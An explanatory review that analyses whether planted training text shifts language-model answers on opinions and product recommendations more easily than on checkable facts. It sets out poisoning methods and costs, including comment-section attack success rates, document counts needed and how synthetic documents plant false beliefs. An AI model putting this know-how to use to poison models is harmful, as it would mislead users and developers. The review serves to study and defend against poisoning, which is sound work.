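# Are opinion and product questions easier to poison than checkable facts in language models?

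## What is untriggered poisoning, and what separates an opinion question from a checkable fact?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of a word). It learns to predict from an enormous body of text, much of it copied from the public web, where anyone can write. In data poisoning, someone plants text where a model's developers will collect it, hoping to change how the finished model behaves. In untriggered poisoning, the change affects everyone who asks about a certain subject, with no special phrase needed to set it off. For example, a printer maker might want chatbots to recommend its printers, or a government might want them to describe it favorably.

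People who discuss this threat often assume that recommendations and political judgements are easier to poison than plain facts. This is plausible, but testing it requires defining some terms, and the line between opinion and fact is less clear than it sounds.

### How text gets into a model

Developers build a chatbot in stages. The first, pretraining, uses by far the most text. Developers run up to trillions of tokens through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example requests with good replies. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they take pairs of replies to the same request, one marked as better, and raise the probability of the better reply relative to the worse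 one. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own replies and makes the high-scoring kinds more common.

A model can also be pretrained further on newer text with the same next-token objective, which is called continued pretraining. Researchers like it because they can plant text in a finished model without paying to train one from scratch. In one variant, synthetic document finetuning (SDF), they generate many documents that treat a chosen claim as true and train the model on them.

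A chatbot with web search can also retrieve a planted page while it composes an answer, so the page may sway the answer without having been in the training data. But preferences learned in training still matter even in chatbots that can search. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to recommend and then pick a brand in 42 product categories with web search available, and it never searched. This was a spot check of one model, but it shows that a recommendation can come entirely from training.

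A poisoner is usually assumed to have little control. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can add documents to the pretraining data but cannot choose the order in which the model sees them, does not know the model's design and has no influence over post-training. Post-training data is harder to poison because companies often check it by hand, which nobody can do for trillions of tokens of web text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how news that a government scripts for its own citizens spreads across the web and into training data. The paper calls this mechanism similar to poisoning, except that it does not require intent.

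### With a trigger and without one

Most research on poisoning concerns triggers, also called backdoors. A trigger is a phrase that switches on a planted behaviour, which otherwise stays hidden. A harmless example comes from *Gaperon* (2025), a suite of English-French language models whose developers planted two odd sequences of text in the pretraining data. One switches the model's output from English to French and the other from English to German.

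Untriggered poisoning changes a model's answers to ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues call their version "belief manipulation", and their usual example is a model that always rates HP printers above Epson printers. "Belief" here, like "prefer" in most of this literature, is shorthand for the model giving one answer a higher probability than another.

A trigger phrase usually appears in almost no other text, so the planted documents are the model's only evidence about what follows it. Without a trigger, poisoned text about printers is mixed in with everything else people have written about printers. The part of that writing that supports the answer the poisoner wants to displace is called competing text. Nobody finds a trigger by accident, but anyone who asks about printers could get a poisoned recommendation. Because it looks exactly like an honest one, detecting it takes a clean baseline,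 meaning the same model trained without the poison.

### Measuring the dose

Researchers report the dose of planted text in three units, and comparing figures in different units can easily mislead.

Studies most often measure poison as a share of the training tokens. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on 100 billion tokens and planted 0.1%, or 100 million tokens. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) covers poisoned web comments averaging 37.5 words, roughly 50 tokens at the usual conversion rate. A poisoner would need about two million such comments to fill 100 million tokens.

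A second way to measure poisoning is by the number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models whose training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. If each document had 1,000 tokens, the poisoned documents would make up about 0.004% of the smallest set and 0.0001% of the largest. The percentage falls more than fortyfold while the attack works about as well, which suggests that percentage is the wrong measure for this kind of attack. But the finding concerns backdoors, and a fixed number of documents might not be enough for a subject on which a larger training set also contains more competing text.

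The third unit is tokens per claim. A poisoner with 100 million tokens can use them all to promote one printer or spread them over 100 claims, at a million tokens each. The overall poisoning percentage is therefore a poor measure of how heavily any one claim was targeted unless the number of claims is also known.

Text that an attacker posts online does not necessarily end up in a model's training data. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. In simulation, text-extraction software preserved about 72% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the pages then passed the filters of an open training pipeline. Together, these rates give a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data, so landing 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts. They posted nothing on live sites, and sites with good defences against bots would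 raise the number of attempts needed. If 0.13% of pages were poisoned, the poisoned share of tokens would be lower, because a comment is only a small part of its page.

The "poison ratio" in studies of continued pretraining can also mislead. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) used ratios from 10% to 100%, but these can't be compared directly with 0.1% because they are the share of false statements in a training text made up entirely of statements about the items under test. The ratio excludes the text used in the model's original pretraining.

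### Measuring the effect

The standard measure of effect compares two answers to one question. Take a question x with rival answers A and B. The margin is

margin = log p(A | x) − log p(B | x)

where p(A | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer A after the question x. When an answer runs to several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens, each given those before it. A positive margin means that the model prefers A and a negative one that it prefers B. The size of the margin measures how firmly. Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities simply for being longer, which is why experimenters like pairs that match except for the names: "HP makes more reliable printers than Epson" against the same sentence with the names swapped.

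A model's prior is how it would answer before any poison, and the margin measures it. A flip is a change in the margin's sign. Suppose a model asked to recommend a printer gives HP a probability of 0.03 and Epson 0.02, a margin of +0.41 in natural logarithms. If planted text swaps the two probabilities, the margin becomes −0.41 and the answer flips. Suppose the same model, asked which mountain is higher, gives "Everest" 0.2 and "Mont Blanc" 0.0002, a margin of +6.9. If planted text moves these to 0.1 and 0.001, the margin falls to +4.6 and the answer doesn't flip. An experiment that counts flips would record a success on the printers and a failure on the mountains, even though the planted text moved the mountain margin by 2.3 and the printer margin by only 0.8.

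Flip counts also need a clean baseline because, when two brands are about equally favoured, a model will prefer the poisoner's choice about half the time by chance. The unpoisoned models of Graf and colleagues did so on 51% to 57% of the test questions, depending on the model's size and stage of training. A poisoned model that scores 60% has therefore moved by only 3 to 9 points.

The margin also compares only two answers, and a real chatbot may give neither. Churina and colleagues sorted what their models actually wrote into correct, poisoned and ambiguous, and typically 25% to 35% of it was ambiguous. So even when the margin flips and the poisoner's answer becomes more likely than its rival, a user may still not see it.

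### From Everest to autocracy

Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, a 2018 survey of 5,035 American adults, classed a statement as factual if objective evidence could prove or disprove it, a test many fact-checkers use. A false statement can therefore be factual. The claim that Americans pay more per head for health care than people in any other developed country counts as factual, and "Democracy is the greatest form of government" counts as opinion. Pew put statements that combine both elements, such as the claim that voter fraud "has undermined the results of our elections", in a borderline class.

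People who build tests for language models want a stricter standard because they have to grade the answers. For SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) required each question to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time, and kept a question only if a second person independently reached the same answer. Below, a checkable fact is a claim that an agreed reference answer of this kind can show to be true or false, and an opinion question is one that has no such answer.

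Opinion questions and checkable facts lie on a range, with well-documented facts at one end. For example, any atlas confirms that Everest is higher than Mont Blanc, and a model's training data will include many documents containing that fact.

An obscure or very recent fact, such as the founding year of a small company, is just as checkable, but almost nothing has been written about it. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018 for search queries that return few or no results. *Data Voids*, by Golebiewski and boyd, describes how people with an agenda fill the gap with their own material. In training data, a data void is a question on which little or no text exists. Anyone who writes about the small company may therefore supply most of what a model learns about it.

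Some comparisons are opinion questions largely because people ask them without naming a criterion. The answer to "Which is the better printer, HP or Epson?" depends on whether the buyer cares about paper jams, photo quality or the cost of ink. If people specified one of these, a test laboratory could settle the question.

A question of pure preference has no unstated criterion that could be specified to make it checkable. For example, one of Parikh's questions asks models to choose a sauce, and no experiment could show that pesto is better than ketchup.

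Contested judgements are another kind of question. Waight and colleagues used the example "Is China an autocracy?" There is plenty of relevant evidence about elections, courts and the press, but the parties disagree about what the word requires and how to weigh the evidence, and some of them have a large stake in the answer. A model can still give a definite answer to a disputed question. The open model that Waight and colleagues started from answered with a definite yes.

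Experiments do not always follow these distinctions. Zhang and colleagues divided their test questions into product recommendations and factual comparisons, and put the choice between the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines under products. When Graf and colleagues reused the pair, one of their planted questions was "If I want fewer side effects, should I choose Pfizer or Moderna?", and the planted answer appealed to what studies show. Clinical trials record side effects, so although the answer may differ by age group, the question is partly a matter of evidence, and a poisoned answer to it can be false.

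One of the factual comparisons, which asks whether Yahoo or Google handles more daily searches, has the opposite problem. It has a true answer on any given day, but that answer can change. The question sets behind *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) sort answers into those that never change, those that change over several years, and those that change within a year or less. For practical purposes, mountain heights belong in the first group, but search traffic does not. SimpleQA's questions address this problem by including a date or some other limit. For example, one asks about a character's partner in season 13 of a television series rather than her partner in general.

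An experiment may find that poisoning affects "product" and "fact" questions differently, or that it doesn't, partly because of how the questions were classified.

### The claim under test

Part of the common claim is that language models have only a weak prior on opinion questions, because the training text is divided or sparse, so a small amount of planted text can change which answer they favor.

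Checkable facts also have three protections against poisoning. Competing text contradicts the false claim wherever the subject comes up. A model that has seen both versions may qualify its answer or decline to commit, so the user sees a weaker version of the false claim. Post-training rewards truthful answers, which graders can recognise on factual questions but not on matters of taste.

Models don't necessarily have weak preferences on opinion questions, since a model might favour one brand very strongly before anyone poisons it. They can also hedge on opinion questions as well as on facts. When Parikh asked 102 models to recommend a brand and then pick one, 17% of the replies gave a list, a question or a refusal instead of a pick.

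The claim also conflates whether a question has an agreed reference with how much text supports the answer a model already gives. Everest has both a reference and plenty of text. The small company's founding year has a reference but almost no text, and a famous brand may have a lot of favourable text but no reference. If the amount of text protects an answer, the founding year should be as easy to poison as any opinion, and the famous brand might be hard to poison. If checkability protects an answer, because graders reward true answers, the founding year should be harder to poison than an equally obscure matter of taste, at least after post-training.

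## Why would the same planted text change an opinion and leave a fact standing?

The usual explanation is that a model starts out undecided on opinions and nearly certain of facts, so an amount of planted text that changes its opinion barely affects its confidence in a fact. Arithmetic can make this more precise, but the examples use invented numbers and the formulas simplify training, so they only illustrate the argument.

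### Counting texts

Suppose that a model's answer follows the balance of the texts it has read. If *a* texts support one answer and *b* texts support its rival, the model gives the first answer with probability a / (a + b). A poisoner who plants *k* texts for that answer raises the probability to

(a + k) / (a + b + k)

If the training data contains 300 texts in favour of each of two printer brands, a model asked to choose between them starts at 50% for each. After 1,000 planted texts for one brand, 1,300 of the 1,600 texts favour it, and its probability rises to about 81%.

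A well-documented fact might have 20,000 texts that state it correctly and 20 that repeat a particular falsehood, so the falsehood starts at 0.1% of the total. Planting the same 1,000 texts raises its share to about 4.9% (1,020 of 21,020). The poisoner would have to plant 19,980 texts to match the number of correct ones, whereas a single text is enough to break the tie in the printer example.

In a data void, the formula gives an extreme result because one planted text is 100% of the record. But a real model that has read nothing about a small company can still guess from similar companies. We can allow for this in the formula by adding a few imaginary texts for each answer. With ten on each side, one planted text moves the answer only from 50% to 52%, but 100 move it to 92%. A data void is still easy to poison, though one text probably won't be enough.

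The formula also shows how a larger training set can dilute planted texts. If a set ten times larger contains ten times as many texts on both subjects, the same 1,000 planted texts take the printer brand to 57% instead of 81%, and the falsehood to 0.6% instead of 4.9%. This dilution mostly doesn't affect triggers, because they have almost no competing text.

The planted text moves the margin further on the fact than on the printers. Measured in natural logarithms, the chosen printer brand goes from level with its rival to a lead of 1.5, while the falsehood goes from 6.9 behind the truth to 3.0 behind, a gain of 3.9. The falsehood gains more because 1,000 texts multiply its support by 51 and the printer brand's support by only about 4. So, if models count texts, facts are not harder to push, but the falsehood starts so far behind that it still loses.

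### Turning scores into probabilities

A language model does not keep tallies of texts. It gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(A) = e^(score of A) / sum of e^(score) over all answers

The margin between two answers is the difference in their scores. We can treat planted text as adding a fixed amount to one of those scores.

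If a user asks for a printer recommendation and ten products have equal scores, each has a probability of 10%. Adding 2 to one product's score multiplies its weight by e², about 7.4, while the other nine keep a weight of 1 each. Its probability rises to 7.4 / 16.4, or about 45%, and the others drop to about 6% each. A falsehood whose score trails the truth by 7 starts with a probability of about 0.09%. Adding 2 to its score narrows the gap to 5 and raises its probability to 0.67%.

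The planted text gives the same push in both cases, and only the starting margin between the answers differs. Softmax turns that push into a large change in probability when the answers are evenly matched and a very small one when one answer dominates. On a question with two possible answers, a tiny push adds about 275 times as many percentage points to an answer that starts at 50% as to one that starts at 0.09%.

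How a chatbot picks its answer also matters. If it always gives the most probable answer, a push of just 0.1 makes it recommend the chosen printer every time, though this raises the printer's probability only from 10% to 10.9%. It gives the false answer only if the push exceeds 7. If it draws answers at random according to their probabilities, a push of 2 raises the share of users who get the false answer from one in 1,100 to about one in 150.

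The shakiest assumption here is that the planted text pushes equally hard on opinions and facts. In next-token training, a text changes a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token, so surprising text pushes harder. A planted falsehood that starts at a probability of 0.09% pushes at almost full strength until it is nearly as probable as the truth. Planted praise for a printer pushes at 90% of full strength at first and at 55% once the printer reaches a probability of 45%. This difference narrows the gap between opinions and facts.

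In ordinary pretraining, competing text pushes back. Each text that supports the truth lowers the falsehood's score by an amount proportional to p. If there are F false texts and T true ones, the pushes balance when

F × (1 − p) = T × p

which gives p = F / (F + T). This is the counting formula again, so counting is roughly where pretraining would settle if a model learned each question separately and trained for long enough.

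In continued pretraining, the new text may contain few or no statements of the correct fact. The model's preference for the true answer then comes only from earlier training, and enough repetition of the falsehood could erase that preference, however strong it was. An experiment that plants falsehoods this way may therefore make facts look easier to poison than they would be in pretraining from scratch.

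### Support from related text

Facts are connected to other facts, which both examples leave out. Texas covers about 696,000 square kilometres. Suppose planted text gives its area as 400,000. That would make Texas smaller than California, which covers 424,000, but lists of American states by size put Texas second, after Alaska. Tables of population density give Texas about 42 people per square kilometre in 2020, but dividing its 29 million residents by 400,000 gives 73. Atlases, driving distances and comparisons with European countries also conflict with the false figure. These texts can contradict the falsehood without mentioning it, so counting only texts that state the area outright underestimates the amount of competing text.

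Training doesn't make a model do these sums, but the same weights produce its answers about area, rank and density, so text about rank and density probably helps the model keep giving the correct area. A model that has learned the false area may also contradict itself when a user asks about the subject in a different way. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) saw something like this in *Believe It or Not* when they trained a model on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law (the real law is an inverse square). The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

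The claim "HP makes more reliable printers than Epson" is connected to fewer of a model's other answers than a checkable fact is. A model can adopt the claim without changing its answers about ink, paper sizes or the history of either company.

However, a poisoner can plant related text too. For each false claim, Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, reasons and consequences, and then generated thousands of documents from that description. When they tried to improve a batch of poor documents, making them agree with the description and state the claim clearly helped a lot, while making them look realistic helped much less. Using a wider variety of documents made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in related tasks. So a well-connected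 fact probably takes more work to poison, because the poisoner also has to write text about its consequences.

### Do models count?

*Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) gives early evidence that frequency matters. Kang and Choi studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (weights) and public training data. For each fact, they counted the documents in which the subject and a possible answer both appear. In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the model's answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. This rose to 95% of errors on the facts whose right answer was rarest alongside the subject. For example, GPT-J said that Tim Mitchell was born in London, which appears with his name in 246 documents. The right answer, Detroit, appears with his name in 19.

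They also tried a rule that ignores meaning and always picks the word that appears with the subject in the most documents. When they limited the choice to suitable answers, the rule got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J.

This supports counting, but the models seem to count how often words appear together rather than how often a statement is made. An article that denies a rumour also puts the two names in the same document. Kang and Choi did not test denials, but if co-occurrence is what matters, some text that defends the truth could help the falsehood. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu found that models finetuned on a limited amount of text tend to learn which words occur together and not the fact itself.

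Krestnikov (2026) tested this more directly in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, training models from scratch on mathematics problems. In one set-up, each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule. A model that only counted how often each solution appeared would split its probability evenly. Among solutions of equal length, the correct one got between 46.7% and 49.3%, depending on the model's size, so the models did not favor the correct solutions.

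When Krestnikov made 60% of the solutions false, the models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs. With 80% false, they preferred it in 90%. The formula predicts that they would prefer the more common answer every time, so the results were noisier than the formula but moved in the direction it predicts.

Errors did worse when they followed no rule. When each wrong solution contained a random mistake, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected from counts alone. Smaller models didn't favour the correct answer on the same problems. The truth may therefore have a modest advantage over scattered mistakes, but this wouldn't hinder a poisoner, because planted texts all make the same claim. In a similar test on real text, Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme, so that every "France"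 became "Japan". The models didn't favour the true paragraphs over the altered ones.

Krestnikov worked alone with models of up to about 3 billion parameters, mostly on synthetic mathematics, and makes no claims about commercial systems. One false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, was an exception. With it, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer 55.6% of the time, and Krestnikov could not establish why. Still, the experiment gives little support to the idea that next-token training favours true statements because they are true.

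### Does the starting margin predict the outcome?

The best evidence for the margin argument comes from an experiment with no opinion questions. Slocum and colleagues trained 24 false claims, one at a time, into Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They chose claims that contradict existing text to different degrees. A false report about an event after the model's training cutoff contradicts nothing in the training data. A false report about an earlier event contradicts some news coverage, and an inverse cube law of gravity contradicts basic physics.

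Before training, they gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the log-probability of the false option. On most of their measures, this explained about 60% of the variation in how strongly the model went along with each claim after training (r² near 0.6). It was a better predictor than the model's own rating of how plausible each claim was. Less plausible claims also needed more documents. Most claims began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, and the effect on the least plausible ones kept growing with more.

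This shows that starting margins matter even when every claim is a false statement of fact. It is weaker evidence about whether the push is equal, because the outcome also depends on the starting point. Before any training, the model already leaned towards some of the false claims about recent events, so those claims needed a smaller shift. The sample was also small, with 24 claims.

In Churina and colleagues' continued pretraining, concrete and widely known facts shifted further towards the falsehood than specialised or date-bound ones did, although they should have shifted less if competing text protects a fact. Part of the explanation may be that surprising text changes a model more and that the training text consisted entirely of statements about the tested items, but this doesn't explain why the famous facts' larger starting margin failed to compensate. The experiment covered only 52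 items and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the result may not be general, but it is evidence against a simple link between fame and resistance.

They also found that answers tended to flip suddenly after long periods of stability. Both formulas describe a margin that changes smoothly, but the answer flips as soon as the margin crosses zero, and facts with similar margins would cross at about the same time. The sudden flips are therefore compatible with the theory but don't confirm it.

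### Weighing sources

So far, we have assumed that a model learns equally from every text. It might instead learn more from an encyclopedia than from a forum comment, and this could change which questions are vulnerable.

Suppose reference works have a weight of 1, and comments and customer reviews have a weight of 0.1. If all the text about the two printer brands, planted or not, is comments and reviews, the weights don't change its proportions and the poisoner still reaches 81%. If the 20,000 true texts about the fact come from reference works, the 1,000 planted comments count as 100, and the falsehood reaches 0.5% instead of 4.9%. Weighting sources would then widen the gap between opinions and facts. But if test laboratories and consumer magazines had written most of the printer text, weighting would protect opinions about the brands in the same way.

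It is uncertain whether models weigh sources in training. The classic evidence that they can comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions stating that a nonsense name stood for a famous person, along with questions and answers about the nonsense names. Each definition carried one of two random strings, which acted as a label for its source. Definitions with one string always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the other always disagreed.

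In a second round, the model read new definitions, each marked with one of the two strings, but no questions and answers. It learned more from the definitions that carried the reliable string, even though the only evidence of reliability came from the first round. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it grew with model size. However, when the researchers asked directly who a name stood for, the model did better on definitions with a string it had never seen than on those with the reliable string. They could not explain this, and it did not recur when they combined the two rounds.

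In this experiment, a source became "reliable" because its statements helped the model predict other text. That could happen more readily with facts than with opinions. A false area for Texas doesn't help the model predict the atlases in its training data, while praise for HP may contradict very little of that data. But this is an inference from a small experiment with artificial labels.

Slocum and colleagues looked for the effect in more natural documents and mostly didn't find it. The model absorbed the false claims equally well whether the people and institutions in the documents were well known, fictional or absent. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the documents' effect on some tests, but it also made them more generic, so the cause is unclear. All the documents supported the same claim, so the model never had to choose between a credible source and a dubious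 one in the new text, and the experiment doesn't rule out source weighting when sources disagree.

Researchers have studied disagreement between sources more closely in text that a model reads while answering. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting information about fictional people, products and organisations, and attributed each version to an invented source. Because the subjects were fictional, the models had no relevant knowledge from training. The models generally favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

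Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse these preferences. Further training reduced the models' bias towards repeated claims by up to 79.2%, which suggests that developers can change how much a model relies on repetition rather than credibility. The results apply to retrieval, and a model might handle poisoned training data differently. Even for retrieval, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) lists as an open question how a system should choose which source to treat as the authority when sources conflict. It recommends tests that vary a source's authority separately from how persuasively its claim is written.

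### Famous brands and obscure facts

Buyers' reviews, manufacturers' specifications, reliability surveys and sales reports can give a well-known brand a large lead before any text is planted, while an obscure fact may have almost none.

The following table shows four invented cases in which the planted text adds 2 to the score of the poisoner's answer. The last three cases have only one rival answer.

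| Question | Starting position of the poisoner's answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten similar printers to buy | Level with the others | 10% | 45% |
| A well-documented fact | 7 behind the truth | 0.09% | 0.67% |
| A little-known brand against a famous one | 4 behind the famous brand | 1.8% | 12% |
| The founding year of a small company | 0.5 behind the true year | 38% | 82% |

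The planted text changes the founding year but not the preference for the famous brand. Counting the texts on each side gives a similar result. If 20,000 texts favour the famous brand and 300 favour its rival, 1,000 planted texts raise the rival's share from 1.5% to only 6%. If three texts give the company's true founding year, ten planted texts with a false year make up 77% of the total.

The amount of existing text also matters separately from the margin between the answers. Suppose two brands each have 30,000 texts in their favour instead of 300. The model still starts at 50%, but 1,000 planted texts now move it only to 50.8%. The planted brand becomes the favourite in both cases, but users who get answers drawn at random would notice a large change with 300 texts per brand and almost none with 30,000.

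*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that read a passage contradicting what they learned in training. It links a model's resistance to both how often a fact appeared in training and whether the fact has one settled version or several competing ones. Which factor matters more depends on the subject. The paper roughly estimates exposure from Wikipedia page views and instability from the frequency of edits to Wikidata, a public database of facts. By these measures, a famous brand rivalry would have plenty of exposure but no settled version, while the founding year of a small company would have a settled version but hardly any exposure.

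Both formulas' predictions depend on the starting margin and the competing text, including related text and possibly the quality of its sources, but not on whether anyone can check the answer. Whether a question asks for an opinion or a fact is only a rough proxy for the margin and competing text, and a poor one for obscure facts and dominant brands. An experiment can therefore show that opinions are easier to poison because they are opinions only if it compares opinion and factual questions with similar margins and similar amounts of competing text.

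## How firmly do unpoisoned models hold their opinions?

The common claim that opinion questions are easier to poison assumes that models start out close to undecided on them. Researchers can check this by asking an unpoisoned model the same question many times and seeing how often its answer changes. The results depend on whether they compare whole lists or individual brands. Chatbots rarely give the same list of recommendations twice, but some brands appear on every list.

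### What repetition can measure

A chatbot usually draws each token at random according to its probability, so the share of runs that give a particular answer estimates that answer's probability. If a model picks Bose headphones in 60 runs and Sony in 30, the margin between them is about 0.7, the natural logarithm of 60/30. If it picks Bose 40 times out of 40, Bose's probability is very likely above 90%, because an answer with a 90% probability would come up 40 times in a row only about 1.5% of the time.

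These estimates also depend on the temperature, a setting that divides every score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With a margin of 1, a model gives the leading answer 2.7 times as often as the runner-up at a temperature of 1, and 7.4 times as often at 0.5, so a low temperature makes a preference look firmer. At a temperature of 0, a model should always give its most probable answer. But identical requests can still produce different text, as *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) notes, because of rounding errors and the way servers batch requests.

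Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't show how much text supports its answer. A model might switch between two heavily reviewed brands from run to run and still be hard to poison, or give the same founding year for a small company every time even though only a few texts support it. People might call both answers weak, but only the choice between brands has a small margin between the top two answers.

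### Changing lists, recurring brands

SparkToro, an audience-research company, published the best-known study of repeated recommendations in early 2026. Its chief executive, Rand Fishkin, works in marketing. His partner in the study, Patrick O'Donnell, co-founded Gumshoe.ai, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers. Fishkin disclosed this and said he had expected such tracking to prove pointless, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*. The study has not been peer reviewed.

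About 600 volunteers put 12 requests for recommendations, on subjects from chef's knives to cancer hospitals, to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search a total of 2,961 times. Two answers to the same request listed the same brands less than 1% of the time, and listed them in the same order about 0.1% of the time. The volunteers kept their usual settings, so some of the variation may reflect differences between users.

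An exact match is a very demanding test, though. If each of ten brands had a 70% chance of appearing in any answer, independently of the others, two answers would name exactly the same brands only 0.4% of the time, even though every brand would appear in most answers.

SparkToro's figures are consistent with this. When 142 people wrote their own requests for headphones for a travelling relative, hardly any two requests were alike, but Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple still appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers. According to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*, answers varied less in small markets and most in very large ones such as novels. Softmax would produce the same pattern, since a model with many similar options has to spread its probability among them.

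An academic audit also found that product lists change when the same question is repeated. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) submitted 117 shopping questions that people had typed into chatbots, each three times. They measured overlap as the number of products in both answers divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 18% for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and 42% for Google's AI Overviews. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

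ChatGPT also stated a preference in the first person ("my pick would be ...") in 79% of the answers that recommended something, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. It sounded the most decided but repeated itself least, so a confident tone is weak evidence of a wide margin.

Other audits disagree about how much the lists change. The marketing agency Fractl found that roughly half the brands changed when it repeated a question, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones*. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) found 79% to 84% overlap between repeated answers. That study compared brands rather than individual products, which may explain part of the gap, since a chatbot can recommend Samsung every time and still name a different phone.

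Answers from live chatbots don't reliably show what a model learned in training, because the chatbots also search the web. In the audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared on average 26% of the websites they displayed. The products in the answers may therefore have changed because of different search results.

Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, removed this problem by turning web search off. They told six commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that they were looking for a product and asked for up to five brands, repeating this 40 times per model in each of five categories. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in all 240 lists of cordless drills, while Craftsman and Black+Decker, both large brands, appeared in none. Cat food and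 boat cruises each also had five brands that appeared in every list.

This result is evidence against the idea that models have no firm opinions about products. It shows a large margin between the brands on the list and those left off, but less about the margins among the five, because a brand can make every list without being the model's favourite. Even among the five, the models consistently ranked DeWalt highest.

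### The wording of the question

A model's preference among brands also depends on what a user asks. Parikh asked the same 102 models to name a brand in each category, and also to recommend and pick one. When naming a brand, a model gave its own most common answer 89% of the time, but it picked that brand only 31% of the time. In 26 of the 42 categories, the brand picked most often across all the models differed from the one named most often. For example, the models most often named Nike for running shoes and Chrome for browsers, but most often picked Brooks and Firefox.

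When the models were choosing or recommending brands instead of naming them, they mostly moved to the same new brand. The most common brand in a category made up 76% of the answers when the models were naming brands and 60% to 69% when they were choosing or recommending them. Someone trying to poison recommendations for running shoes would therefore have to displace Brooks, even though the models name Nike first.

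Parikh also measured margins in three open model families by reading the probabilities of competing brands. For the 26 categories where the pick differed from the named brand, he offered each model a short list containing both. Before post-training, the models gave the commonly picked brand 54% to 63% of the two brands' combined probability. That is a margin of only about 0.2 to 0.5, which supports the premise that opinions start out weak. DPO then raised the share by 11 to 24 points. But these are averages, and strong preferences for the picked brand in some categories could cancel out strong preferences for the named brand in others.

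One of his questions without brands shows that a model can have a strong preference on a matter of taste, and that post-training can reverse it. Asked to choose a sauce, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model, gave ketchup a probability of 72% and pesto 5% before post-training, a margin of 2.7. After DPO, pesto had 67% and ketchup 6%, a margin of 2.4 the other way.

For brands, the change did not come from text about the brands. Parikh searched the 260,000 pairs of replies used in OLMo 3's DPO for requests for advice in the 26 categories. Across the matching pairs, the better replies named the commonly picked brand three times and the worse replies once. He suspects that the models picked up the preferences of the AI systems that judged which replies were better. If so, a model can form a fairly firm preference from very little text about a brand, and counting such texts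 would not predict it.

Details about the user also change the answer. Malthouse and colleagues tried 20 descriptions of people who needed a drill, including a weekend builder who learns from YouTube. Craftsman, which had been absent from every earlier list, appeared in 35% of the new ones. L.L.Bean, also absent at first, appeared in only 5% of the lists for people who needed a hiking jacket. When the researchers used phrases from each brand's marketing, Craftsman rose to 81% and L.L.Bean to 89%. The models had evidently learned about both brands in training but didn't mention them in answer to an ordinary question. A poisoner might therefore find it easier to get a product recommended in answer to a narrow question than a general one.

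Language can matter even more. In *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026), global suppliers dominated the answers when the question was in English, but the same model named a local supplier in every run when the question was in the local language. Testing in only one language would have made the model's answer look stable.

### Political and moral questions

Most of the evidence on political opinions comes from questionnaires such as the Political Compass Test, which places respondents on an economic and a social axis based on whether they agree or disagree with 62 statements. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that most earlier studies had forced models to choose one of the test's options. When they removed that requirement, the models gave substantively different answers. Answers also changed depending on how the choice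 was forced, when the prompt was paraphrased, and when models gave open-ended replies. This suggests small margins between the models' preferred answers and the alternatives, but some of the change may have come from models hedging when they were free to.

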